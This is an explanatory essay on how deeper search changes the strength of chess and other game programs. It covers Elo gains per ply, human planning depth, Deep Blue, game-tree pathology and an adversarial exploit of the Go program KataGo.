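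Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, added a fixed-depth search to a small neural network that could play chess without searching. One ply of search made the program 34 points weaker, because it would capture a piece without checking whether the opponent could recapture. Two plies made it 103 points stronger than the network alone, four plies 238 and six plies 447. At seven plies it had stopped improving.

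### Gains from more search when there is no fixed depth

Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search have no depth setting to raise, but one can give them more cycles per move. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days, at a rental cost of about $43, and then measured its strength with different amounts of search:

| Search cycles per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
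|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The network is the same in every row, so search alone accounts for the 1,593-point difference between the first and last rows. Each tenfold increase in search adds fewer points than the one before.

Braun's opponents were versions of Stockfish 13, each limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Their ratings came from *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a test of more than 110,000 matches that found the same flattening in Stockfish itself. Braun's ratings are less precise than their four digits suggest. Each comes from 100 games, and at 100 cycles per move, estimates from two different opponents differed by 128 points. At the larger budgets, the program also examined several lines at once, which can make the search slightly worse. These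 problems are far too small to explain a fall from 798 points to 137.

Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, had a similar curve. Doubling its search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while doubling it from about two million to four million added 79.

Alsakka's network gained more evenly. With Monte Carlo tree search in place of a fixed depth, its rating rose by 286 points at 800 cycles and then by roughly 55 with each doubling, up to 12,800 cycles. Alsakka also ran into the problem Heinz had complained of. In a direct match of thousands of games, a new way of distributing the search was about 200 points weaker than the old one for the same number of cycles. Judging by ratings with an error of 89 points either way, it had seemed to match the old one's strength with about a fifth of the computation.

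### How a steady gain comes to look sudden

None of these programs goes from weak to strong in a single step. Someone playing against one could easily think it does, because players see wins and losses, not Elo points.

Suppose that each ply adds exactly 200 points, close to the average in the early experiments, and that the program plays a fixed opponent who starts out 400 points ahead. For the last column, suppose that there are no draws and that the two play ten games:

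| Extra plies | Program's rating lead | Program's expected score | Chance that it wins at least six games of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | +200 | 76% | 93% |
| 4 | +400 | 91% | 99.9% |

Each extra ply multiplies the ratio of the program's points to the opponent's by about 3.2, so the four plies take that ratio from 1:10 to 10:1. If the opponent had started 800 rating points ahead, on the flat part of the curve, the first extra ply would have raised the program's score only from 1% to 3%, a change that would probably have gone unnoticed.

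The last column rises even more steeply. Searching two plies deeper takes the program from almost certain to lose the ten-game match to almost certain to win it.

ProDeo's figures suggest how the hobbyist's results might change when the program's search depth is raised from four plies to six or seven. ProDeo gained 453 points between four plies and six, and 640 between four and seven. If the hobbyist was 200 points stronger than the four-ply version, the hobbyist's expected score would fall from 76% to 19% against six plies and 7% against seven. A reversal like this doesn't require an unusually large gain from any single ply if the two players start fairly close in strength.

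### Whether the jump lies in the yardstick

Researchers have had much the same argument about language models. Some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear abruptly in larger ones, so researchers called them emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these jumps might be an illusion created by the choice of metric. According to the summary of their argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the jumps appear under all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, while underlying measures such as the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) improve smoothly.

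Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as it grows. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

This argument explains a good deal about the results in chess. The jump from 9% to 91% above comes entirely from converting a steady gain in strength into a score. Counting only who wins a ten-game match makes the jump sharper, even though the program is the same.

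A better scale wouldn't necessarily remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared language models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On certain tasks, performance began to rise only once the loss fell below a particular value, and this threshold remained under continuous metrics. Stockfish's shallow searches are a rough parallel in chess. Its gain per step rose from about 20 Elo points to 254, and since the gains are already measured in Elo, the shape of the score curve can't be the cause.

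One can accept the arithmetic and still reply that the sudden change is real. Someone who designs a test for language models can choose whether to give credit for a partly correct answer, but a chess game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss. If the hobbyist used to win most games and now loses nearly all of them, their results have really changed, even if the program improved at a constant rate. The measurement argument is a good reason not to look for a special mechanism at the fifth or sixth ply, but it doesn't show that little has changed for the hobbyist. It also has a practical use. While the program was still losing every game to the hobbyist, Elo measurements from games against weaker opponents could have helped predict the change.

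### Why copies may exaggerate the gap

All the figures from matches between copies may overstate how much an extra ply helps against other opponents. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, and the deeper one searches many of the same lines one ply further, so the shallower copy has no knowledge that the deeper one lacks. A different opponent may have knowledge that both copies lack, or may avoid the kind of position in which the extra ply would have decided the game.

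Programmers who test their work this way expect the gains to shrink against other opponents. In *Issue with self play testing*, another forum discussion, one of them explains that an improved version profits from blind spots in the old version that a different program may not share. The common view is that testing against a copy usually overestimates an improvement, but another participant points out that it can also underestimate one if the copy never brings about the positions where the improvement would help.

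Adding up the gains from single steps also usually exaggerates the total. In rebel13.nl's tests, one copy of Stockfish 9 had two, four or eight times as much thinking time as the other. At the fastest setting, three successive doublings added 109, 94 and 83 points, a total of 286. But the version with eight times as much time led by only 253 when it played the version with the least time directly. In most of rebel13.nl's other comparisons, the direct result was also lower than the sum, usually by a smaller margin, though in one match of only 100 games it was slightly higher. Heinz's total of 890 points for seven plies is probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

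None of these experiments measured how much of a rating gain in games between copies carries over to games against humans. If all of ProDeo's 453 points carried over, the hobbyist's expected score would drop from 76% to 19%. If only two-thirds did, it would drop to 36%, and the hobbyist would still win fairly often.

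## People against programs: four-in-a-row, Belle and Deep Blue

A shallower copy of a chess program looks ahead exactly as far as its setting allows, but people don't search to a set depth. They follow a few lines of play a long way, ignore most others and can't reliably report afterwards what they looked at. Whether searching extra plies helps a program beat a person depends largely on how far ahead that person looks.

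### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated how far ahead people look in a game harder than tic-tac-toe but much simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions.

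The researchers wrote a program that plays somewhat like a person and fitted its settings to each participant's moves. The program scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. In each round of its search, it takes the line of play that currently scores best for both sides, adds the possible next moves to its end, drops those that score much worse than the best one, and updates the scores by minimax. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. To reproduce human mistakes, the program adds random noise to its scores and ignores some patterns on the board, as a person might when their attention lapses. Planning depth is the length, in plies, of the best line when the search stops.

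The model predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to. Observers who knew the game correctly distinguished its play from human play only 55.4% of the time. It also tended to search the squares that eye tracking showed people looking at. Removing either the search or the lapses of attention made the model worse at predicting people's moves.

The best-fitting planning depths were between 4 and 6. In a learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions, and their average rating rose by 90 Elo points, give or take 26. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and found that slightly worse evaluation lowered the rating by 6.6. These effects add up to about 75 points, so the model doesn't explain the whole gain. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, depth and attention also improved,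 as did evaluation, which had started at a lower level.

Planning depth rose by about one ply between the first session and the last, so one ply of human planning was worth roughly 36 points. In the early chess experiments, a ply of search was worth 200 or more. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but some difference is expected because a person who plans one ply further does so along a few lines, while a program does so along all of them.

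A planning depth of 4 to 6 doesn't mean that people see that many moves clearly. The model's noise accumulates along each line of play, so it plans the first few moves concretely and later ones only loosely. Participants reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies also found lower numbers. The model also stops searching at a random point, often after its choice has settled. A version that stopped once its decision was unlikely to change gave lower depths, but depth still increased with skill.

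People played this game with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth rose by about 0.6 plies from the shortest limit to the longest, but they didn't play any better. The fitted model suggests that they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper.

### How far chess players look

The evidence from chess comes mostly from players thinking aloud. Adriaan de Groot began this work in the 1940s and found that grandmasters searched hardly any deeper than much weaker players. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes to choose a move in one of de Groot's positions:

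| Level | Elo rating | Mean depth in plies | Positions mentioned | First moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 5.0 | 58 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 4.6 | 58 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 3.7 | 57 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 2.9 | 34 | 4.8 |

Mean depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 Elo points. The deepest line each master followed averaged 9.1 plies, compared with 6 for class B players. The longest line, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suspected that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so didn't know when to stop.

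These depths may be too low for chess in general. Players' reports include only what they put into words, and Gobet thought the position might be too easy to make masters search deeply. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that strong players searched much deeper than weaker ones. Strong masters' figures for depth, speed and number of positions were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reconciles these results with the older ones by explaining that experts rely on familiar patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a complex position requires it.

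A master in Gobet's experiment considered about three first moves out of several dozen legal ones, and mentioned 58 positions in all. A program that searches four plies without pruning examines about 1.5 million positions. The master may still see further than the program in the line that matters, but a short forced win can begin with a move the master never considered.

Chess players seem to benefit from more time, at least when the difference is large. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, reports that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a program on a personal computer by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but beat it by 1.5 to 0.5 at normal tournament speed. Two slow games prove little by themselves, but computers also took longer to beat grandmasters in slow games than in fast ones. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes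 for each player, and first did so at tournament speed 11 years later. The slower games gave the computers more time too, so people must have gained more from it.

### When the program begins to see further

Suppose that a person sees everything up to five plies ahead and nothing beyond that. Avoiding a trap takes one ply more than winning from it, so the person can find a forced win in five plies but can't recognise a move that allows one. The same applies to the program at its own search depth. Since forced wins take an odd number of plies, these are the possibilities:

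| Program's search depth | Forced wins that the person allows and the program finds | Forced wins that the program allows and the person finds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 5 plies |
| 5 | 5 plies | 5 plies |
| 6 | 5 plies | none |
| 7 | 5 and 7 plies | none |

The person looks further ahead than a program searching to a depth of four, and can exploit what it misses. At a depth of six, the program looks further ahead than the person, so some moves that used to be safe for the person now lose, even though the person plays exactly as before.

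For this to happen, the program only has to recognise the person's mistake, not set a trap. The same is true of lines that win a piece rather than the game.

How much this matters depends on how often the person makes such a move. If the chance is $p$ on each turn, the chance of doing it at least once in $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to a game of 40 moves by each side. For the last column, suppose the hobbyist scored 76% against the shallower program, still scores 76% in games without such a mistake, and loses every game with one.

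| Chance of a mistake per turn | Chance of at least one in 40 turns | Hobbyist's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 51% |
| 2% | 55% | 34% |
| 5% | 87% | 10% |

At 2%, the hobbyist's results fall by the equivalent of about 320 Elo points, and at 5% they fall by about 590. ProDeo's gain of 453 points from four plies to six, measured against copies of itself, lies between these figures. The calculation leaves out part of the effect, because the deeper program also stops allowing the five-ply wins that the hobbyist used to find.

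The percentages are invented but plausible. In the grandmaster games that Ramanujan and colleagues examined, about 12% of positions at ply 47 had at least one move that allowed the opponent a forced win within five plies. A person who chose such a move in one in six of these positions would make the mistake on about 2% of turns. Including moves that lose only a piece would raise that figure.

### How real players depart from the calculation

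The formula assumes that every turn carries the same independent risk of a mistake. But mistakes are more likely in complicated positions, so they cluster in some games. Suppose half of all games are quiet and carry no risk, while the other half carry a 4% risk per turn. The average risk is still 2% per turn, but the share of games with at least one mistake drops from 55% to 40%.

Players also begin many games with memorised moves. Chassy and Gobet estimated from more than 76,000 games that masters know about 100,000 opening moves, and they describe this knowledge as the product of other people's earlier search. If the first 15 moves are safe, a 2% risk on each of the remaining 25 turns again gives about a 40% chance of at least one mistake.

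A sharp horizon is probably the least realistic assumption. Gobet's masters looked 5 plies ahead on average and 9 in their deepest lines, so they would find some seven-ply wins and miss some three-ply ones. The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that people also overlook patterns already on the board. A shallow program therefore wins some games even when it searches no further than its opponent, and each additional ply lets it exploit a few more of the person's mistakes. The change is more gradual than in the first table, though it can still be large over two or three plies.

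Gobet remarks that, for skilled players, regularly seeing slightly more than the opponent may matter more than occasionally searching very deeply. A program that searches every line to the same depth has this kind of regular advantage.

### Belle at eight plies

Search depth alone doesn't decide games between people and computers, or chess masters would have lost much earlier than they did. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a machine designed only for chess, at Bell Laboratories in 1977. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled that Belle easily searched eight full plies and estimated its rating at about 2300. According to *(Game-)tree searcher search*, Belle became the first machine to earn the United States Chess Federation's master title, in 1983.

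The masters in Gobet's experiment had an average rating of 2317, almost the same as Thompson's figure for Belle, but they looked only 5.0 plies ahead on average. The ratings come from different countries and decades, so the match is rough. Three extra plies might give Belle a 600-point advantage over a shallower copy of itself. With the same advantage over these masters, it would have scored about 97% against them. The masters' knowledge and ability to choose which lines to follow must have made up for most of the difference in depth.

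In the early 1980s, Thompson also tried to work out how deep a program would have to search to compete for the world title. Each doubling of a computer's speed then added about 100 rating points, though Thompson expected the gains to level off eventually. Thompson concluded that 12 or 13 plies would be enough, and later called the calculation "really fake-y".

The guess looks good in hindsight. A program rated 2300 needed about 550 more points to match Garry Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. In Heinz's matches, Fritz 6 gained 425 points between eight plies and twelve. Those gains came against copies of one program, so the agreement may be partly luck.

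### What changed between the two Deep Blue matches

Deep Blue searched about 12 plies when it beat Kasparov in 1997, the depth Thompson had named. The twelfth ply did not necessarily make the difference, because Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. That match was level after four games, but Kasparov then identified the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough.

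For the second match, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480. Thompson estimated that an extra ply was worth 250 points and a doubling of speed was worth 100, so an extra ply required about two and a half doublings. Doubling the number of chips therefore added less than half a ply.

The team changed the evaluation function much more. Campbell and colleagues describe a redesign that increased the number of position features from around 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to correct problems that had appeared in the 1996 games. Hsu writes that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. They also made the weight of each feature adjustable, and changed some of the weights between games during the match.

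The figure of 12 plies also leaves out the search extensions, which followed forcing lines to about 40 plies, and the quiescence search that the chips ran at the end of every line. According to Hsu, in an early measurement a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. A 12-ply program without extensions or quiescence search would have been a much weaker opponent.

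Kasparov also played differently in 1997. He chose unusual openings to take the machine away from its prepared moves, and wrote afterwards that this style hadn't suited him either. Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5. A single game decided the match, and six games are far too few to show which player was stronger.

Deep Blue could hardly have beaten Kasparov in 1997 without its speed. It examined up to 200 million positions a second in the six games, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov at two a second. But nobody isolated the effect of depth, which would have required Kasparov to play the 1996 evaluation function again at the greater speed of 1997.

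### Keeping the threat out of sight

Programs also have a horizon, and people developed a style of play to exploit it. If a program looks 10 plies ahead, its search doesn't reach the payoff of a plan that takes 12 to 20 plies, so the program may do nothing to prevent it. The person builds a small, lasting advantage, such as a pawn that will become dangerous in the endgame, and avoids short-term tactics. Keeping many pieces on the board also helps, because the program then has more moves to examine in each position and can't search as deeply in the same time.

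A strong player knows from experience that certain pawn structures tend to win, and uses this knowledge instead of calculating 20 plies ahead.

Hsu's main example is a four-game match in 1984 between David Levy, an international master, and Cray Blitz, a program running on a Cray supercomputer. The two were of comparable strength, yet Levy won all four games by exploiting typical weaknesses of computers. If two players were equal and never drew, a given player would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four games, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Hsu adds that people learn during a match, which the programs of the time hardly did.

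Some of the hobbyist's success against the four-ply program may have the same source. A regular opponent can discover which threats the program misses and use them again. If these threats take five or six plies to carry out, they stop working as soon as the program searches that far, and part of what the hobbyist learned no longer helps. Threats that take 20 plies still work, but most amateurs are much worse at creating them.

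Anti-computer play had mixed results even in its best years, and it became less effective as programs improved. Playing odd moves to get a program out of its opening book often hurt the person more than the program. In 2002, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, could only draw an eight-game match with Deep Fritz 7, a relative of the program that Heinz had tested. Arimaa, a game similar to chess, was designed to be hard for programs to search. Each player can take up to four steps per turn, which greatly increases the number of possible moves. Programs beat its best human players in 2015.

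### Decades of progress and a single setting

Chess programs as a group took 49 years to climb from beginner strength to above the best human rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program of beginner strength, with a rating of about 800, to 1957. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human had achieved. The starting point is especially uncertain because the early figure comes from a diagram without sources, and computers and people earned their ratings largely against different opponents.

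Chess programs on home computers started later and improved faster. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* traces the best program's rating on the Swedish list from 1631 points in 1984 to above the human level in 2005.

Much of this progress came from faster hardware, but slowly. If computers double in speed every two years and an extra ply takes two and a half doublings, hardware adds one ply every five years. *The New Chess World Champion* notes that the gain from each doubling later fell, first to about 50 Elo points and then closer to 30, and that better algorithms also contributed.

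Based on AI Impacts' dates, programs gained about 43 points a year on average. At that rate, a program would need almost 19 years to go from 400 points below a player to 400 points above, which would lower the player's expected score from 91% to 9%. Someone who bought a new chess computer every few years would have noticed that each was harder to beat than the last, and would have had plenty of time between purchases to improve their own play.

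A hobbyist who raises the search depth from four plies to six or seven gets no such warning. Judging by ProDeo's gains, the deeper search adds as much strength as 10 to 15 years of progress at the historical rate. The program takes longer over each move, while its human opponent's skill stays the same.

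## Games in which deeper search fails to help

In chess, searching deeper almost always made programs stronger. Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently tried to explain why, each using a simple mathematical model of a game tree with an evaluation function that is sometimes wrong. In both models, looking further ahead made the results worse, an effect called game-tree pathology. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, a thesis that includes an edited version of the 1980 analysis, Beal (1999) calls the result disappointing because minimax search worked almost everywhere in practice. The models had to be missing something that real games have.

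### How minimax can multiply errors

A very small case is enough to show the problem. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, assume a game without draws in which every position has two legal moves. The evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability $e$, and its mistakes in different positions are independent. The program searches one ply and takes the better of the two estimates. With $e = 0.1$, its chances of misjudging a position are these:

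| The two continuations, for the player to move | The program misjudges the position if | Probability | With $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both win | it misjudges both | $e^2$ | 0.01 |
| one wins, one loses | it misjudges only the winning one | $e(1-e)$ | 0.09 |
| both lose | it misjudges at least one | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 0.19 |

In the first two cases, one ply of search is more accurate than estimating the position directly. In the third, it is almost twice as likely to be wrong, because a single overrated continuation is enough to make a lost position look won. Any game that both players can win contains lost positions like this, and Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that every interesting game is pathological in places.

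What happens further up the tree depends on how many winning moves a won position has. Suppose there is always exactly one. Let $L$ be the chance of misjudging a lost position and $W$ the chance of misjudging a won one, both from the point of view of the player to move. One ply higher, the chances are

$$L' = 1-(1-W)^2, \qquad W' = L\,(1-W)$$

Both moves from a lost position lead to positions that the opponent wins, so one error of type $W$ is enough to make the lost position look won. A won position looks lost only if the program misjudges the winning move, which leaves the opponent lost, and correctly rejects the other move.

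The table starts from an error rate of 10% at the leaves. The middle columns give the chances of misjudging the position after the program's own move. The last column gives the chance that the program chooses the one winning move, if it tosses a coin whenever both moves look equally good.

| Search depth in plies | Error if the opponent is lost | Error if the opponent is winning | Program finds the winning move |
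|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 86% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 32% | 14% | 77% |
| 5 | 26% | 27% | 73% |
| 6 | 47% | 19% | 67% |
| 7 | 35% | 38% | 64% |

The evaluation function is right 90% of the time at every depth, but a seven-ply search finds the winning move only 64% of the time.

Suppose instead that both moves win in every won position. The program then misjudges a lost position two plies above the leaves only if it misjudges both of the opponent's winning replies to the same move. The chance of that is $1-(1-0.01)^2$, or about 2%. With the same evaluation function, deeper search therefore helps in games where won positions have several winning moves and hurts in games where they have few.

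Beal's model allowed any number of moves per position, $b$. It kept the share of lost positions, $k$, the same at every level, which requires $k = (1-k)^b$. As long as errors are rare, each ply then multiplies the error rate by

$$\frac{bk}{1-k}$$

This factor is 1.24 for two moves per position, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. With more moves to choose from, a lost position has more chances of looking won.

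### Pearl's game and a close relative

These models assume that errors occur at a fixed rate, but a real evaluation function's errors depend on the position. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, therefore tested a real evaluation function on a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study how efficiently programs search. The board is a grid of ones and zeros placed at random. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until a single square is left. If that square is a one, the player who moved last wins. Nau made each square a one with probability 0.382, which gives both players a reasonable chance of winning.

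The evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board. This is a sensible measure, and it becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. A one-ply search picks the right half 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. These figures cover only positions in which one choice wins and the other loses, so guessing would score 50%.

Nau also devised a variant, the incremental game, with the same moves and the same evaluation function. Here every branch of the game tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and a square is a one if the values on the path leading to it add up to more than zero. Good positions therefore tend to lead to other good positions. With 14 moves left, the program chose correctly this often:

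| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and estimated those for the incremental game from 3,200 simulated games. In Pearl's game, a 12-ply search is no better than a coin toss. A 13-ply search stops with two squares left. The player to move then wins if either square is a one, so the count of ones determines the winner and the program never makes a mistake.

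The two games differ only in how the squares get their values. In Pearl's game, the half that a player throws away gives no information about the half that remains, so neighbouring positions are as unrelated as positions from different games.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau suspected that positions in chess and checkers are related as they are in the incremental game. A move changes little on the board, so a player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead a few plies later. Beal came to a similar conclusion by adding clusters to the original model. A cluster is a group of moves from one position that all lead to the same result. With 16 moves per position, deeper search began to reduce errors once about 30% of the groups were clusters.

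Beal then looked for clusters in the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, for which the result of every position is known. If results were distributed at random, all the moves would lead to the same result in about a quarter of positions. The share was between 77% and 86%, depending on the pawn's file, which corresponds to a clustering factor of 0.7 to 0.8 in the model. This is well above the level at which search becomes useful, although an endgame with three pieces may not be typical of chess.

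Pearl instead stressed that chess games can end early, which gives the search some certain results. The traps that make a shallow search dangerous also make a deeper one more reliable. Pearl's own game has no early endings, since every game on a given board lasts the same number of moves. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, also blamed this uniform length, and found that the pathology disappeared when the evaluation function checked for particular patterns that guarantee a win.

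Nau doubted others' suggestion that chess programs do well because their estimates improve towards the end of the game. The programmers Nau consulted disagreed with it, chess programs of the time were notoriously inaccurate in endgames, and Pearl's game was pathological even though its estimates improved enormously.

Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue in *Why Minimax Works* that errors become less probable at greater depths, and that this is enough to remove the pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, even if neighbouring positions are unrelated. Luštrek's 2007 thesis on pathology in search, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, develops the argument with a model in which values are real numbers instead of wins and losses, and the evaluation function adds random noise of the same size at every depth. Minimax narrows the range of values on the way up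 the tree, so values far from the root are more spread out, and the same noise is less likely to change which side appears to be winning. In chess, for example, an error of half a pawn can change the apparent winner of a nearly level position, but not of a position where one side is a queen ahead.

According to *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008), this model is equivalent to Beal's original one except that it uses real numbers, yet it isn't pathological. Luštrek concludes that the early models went wrong by treating errors unrealistically. Better estimates near the end of a game prevent pathology only if the improvement outpaces the errors that minimax adds, which it doesn't in Pearl's game.

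Deeper search can also improve a program's moves while making its scores less accurate. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadikov and colleagues in which this sometimes happened in the endgame of king and rook against king. The search shifted the scores of all the moves in the same direction, so their order stayed the same.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tested the competing explanations together, on artificial game trees and on real games. Pathology was more likely when positions had many legal moves, when the evaluation function could return only a few different values, and when neighbouring positions had unrelated values. It was also more common in real games than most researchers had thought. According to Zuckerman and colleagues' account of the study, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames were pathological,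 although deeper search still helped overall. In kalah, a game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits, deeper search hurt throughout the game if there were enough legal moves. The researchers had changed the rules to make the experiment easier, for example by removing the extra turns that players can earn, so the result may not apply to the game people play.

A program could in principle detect when a deeper search is making its estimate worse. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote one that tracks the estimated error of every value and ignores the search below a position if the direct estimate is more reliable. In a small example with 10% errors at the leaves, this cuts the error two plies up from 17.3% to 9.1%. In an 11-move version of Pearl's game with 20% errors, their seven-ply search made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. The method can't skip lines as alpha-beta pruning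 does, because it needs the errors of the positions that pruning would skip. This would be a serious drawback in most of chess, where deeper search helps anyway.

### Monte Carlo search that gets worse with more time

Monte Carlo tree search can also make this kind of error, even though it averages its results instead of taking the highest or lowest. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) shows this for UCT, the common version that also tends to miss traps in chess, with tests on a family of artificial games.

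Every position in these games is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one move is picked at random to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. Every move from a winning position wins when the critical rate is 0, and only one does when it is 1. The same rate applies to both players.

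UCT also needed an evaluation function with realistic errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan collected Stockfish's estimates for about 100,000 chess positions and sorted them by which side was ahead according to a 20-ply search. They then drew estimates for their artificial positions at random from the matching group. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, mostly 50 plies long, and compared UCT's accuracy after 10 search cycles with its accuracy after up to 100,000.

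At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's choices worse whatever the other settings were. It could choose good moves after 100 cycles but bad ones after 10,000. At 0.9, the decline was clearest when each position had many moves and UCT spread its search evenly among them. At 0.5, the decline almost disappeared. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning had the same problem, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

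This can happen even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, in which the program is winning and has one good move and one bad one. These are the shares of positions below each move that are wins for the program:

| Plies after the program's move | Below the good move | Below the bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
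| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The difference halves with every ply. Most of the positions in a large tree are near the bottom, so if UCT examines all the lines evenly, the averages for the two moves differ clearly after the first few positions but become almost the same after thousands more. Minimax with perfect evaluations would not have this problem, because its result depends only on what each side can force.

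Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT becomes pathological at a critical rate of 1 if the constant $c$, which controls how evenly it spreads its search over $N$ cycles, satisfies

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\log N}}$$

For only 100 cycles, the theorem's value of $c$ is about 330, whereas the UCT experiments on chess traps used 0.4. The theorem therefore has little bearing on settings that anyone would choose. The experiments matter more, because the decline appeared at much lower values of $c$.

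It is still unclear whether deeper search fails to help in real games. Using deep Stockfish searches, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. But they counted every change in which side Stockfish preferred as a change from a win to a loss, even if the position was nearly level both times, so the true share is probably lower. Their artificial games also gave neighbouring positions unrelated errors, unlike chess programs. Braun's small chess network was still getting stronger at 100,000 cycles per move. Even in Pearl's game, UCT showed little or no pathology, although memory limits restricted that test to small boards.

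### A blind spot in Go

Zuckerman and colleagues point out that when a real evaluation function misjudges a position, it often misjudges the positions that follow as well. This makes the runaway growth of errors less likely, but it can also keep a deeper search from correcting the mistake. If the function wrongly scores every position the search reaches as a win, then the highest, lowest and average of those scores are all wins too. The program stays wrong until it searches deep enough to reach a position that it scores correctly.

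The best-known example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Amateurs can defeat this second program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. One program attacks KataGo, a strong Go program, by first letting it surround a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. KataGo scores the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board at once. Human players learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026)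 notes that such positions can defeat a strong Go program even though relative newcomers can handle them.

More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker won almost every game when KataGo chose its moves without searching, and nearly as many when KataGo searched as much as it does in serious play. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, the attacker won most games.

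AlphaZero's developers had argued that a network's odd errors tend to cancel out when a program averages over many positions. That works if the network overrates some positions and underrates others. Here the ring is on the board in almost every position that KataGo examines, and the network makes the same mistake about it each time, so averaging does not remove the error.

The network also guides the search. Because it rates the ring as safe, it gives low probabilities to the moves that would attack or rescue it, and KataGo mostly searches other parts of the board. Reaching the capture in the search would correct the estimate, but a large ring has many empty points next to it, so the capture can be dozens of plies away. An enormous search helps somewhat, probably because some of its lines get close enough to the capture to reveal the danger.

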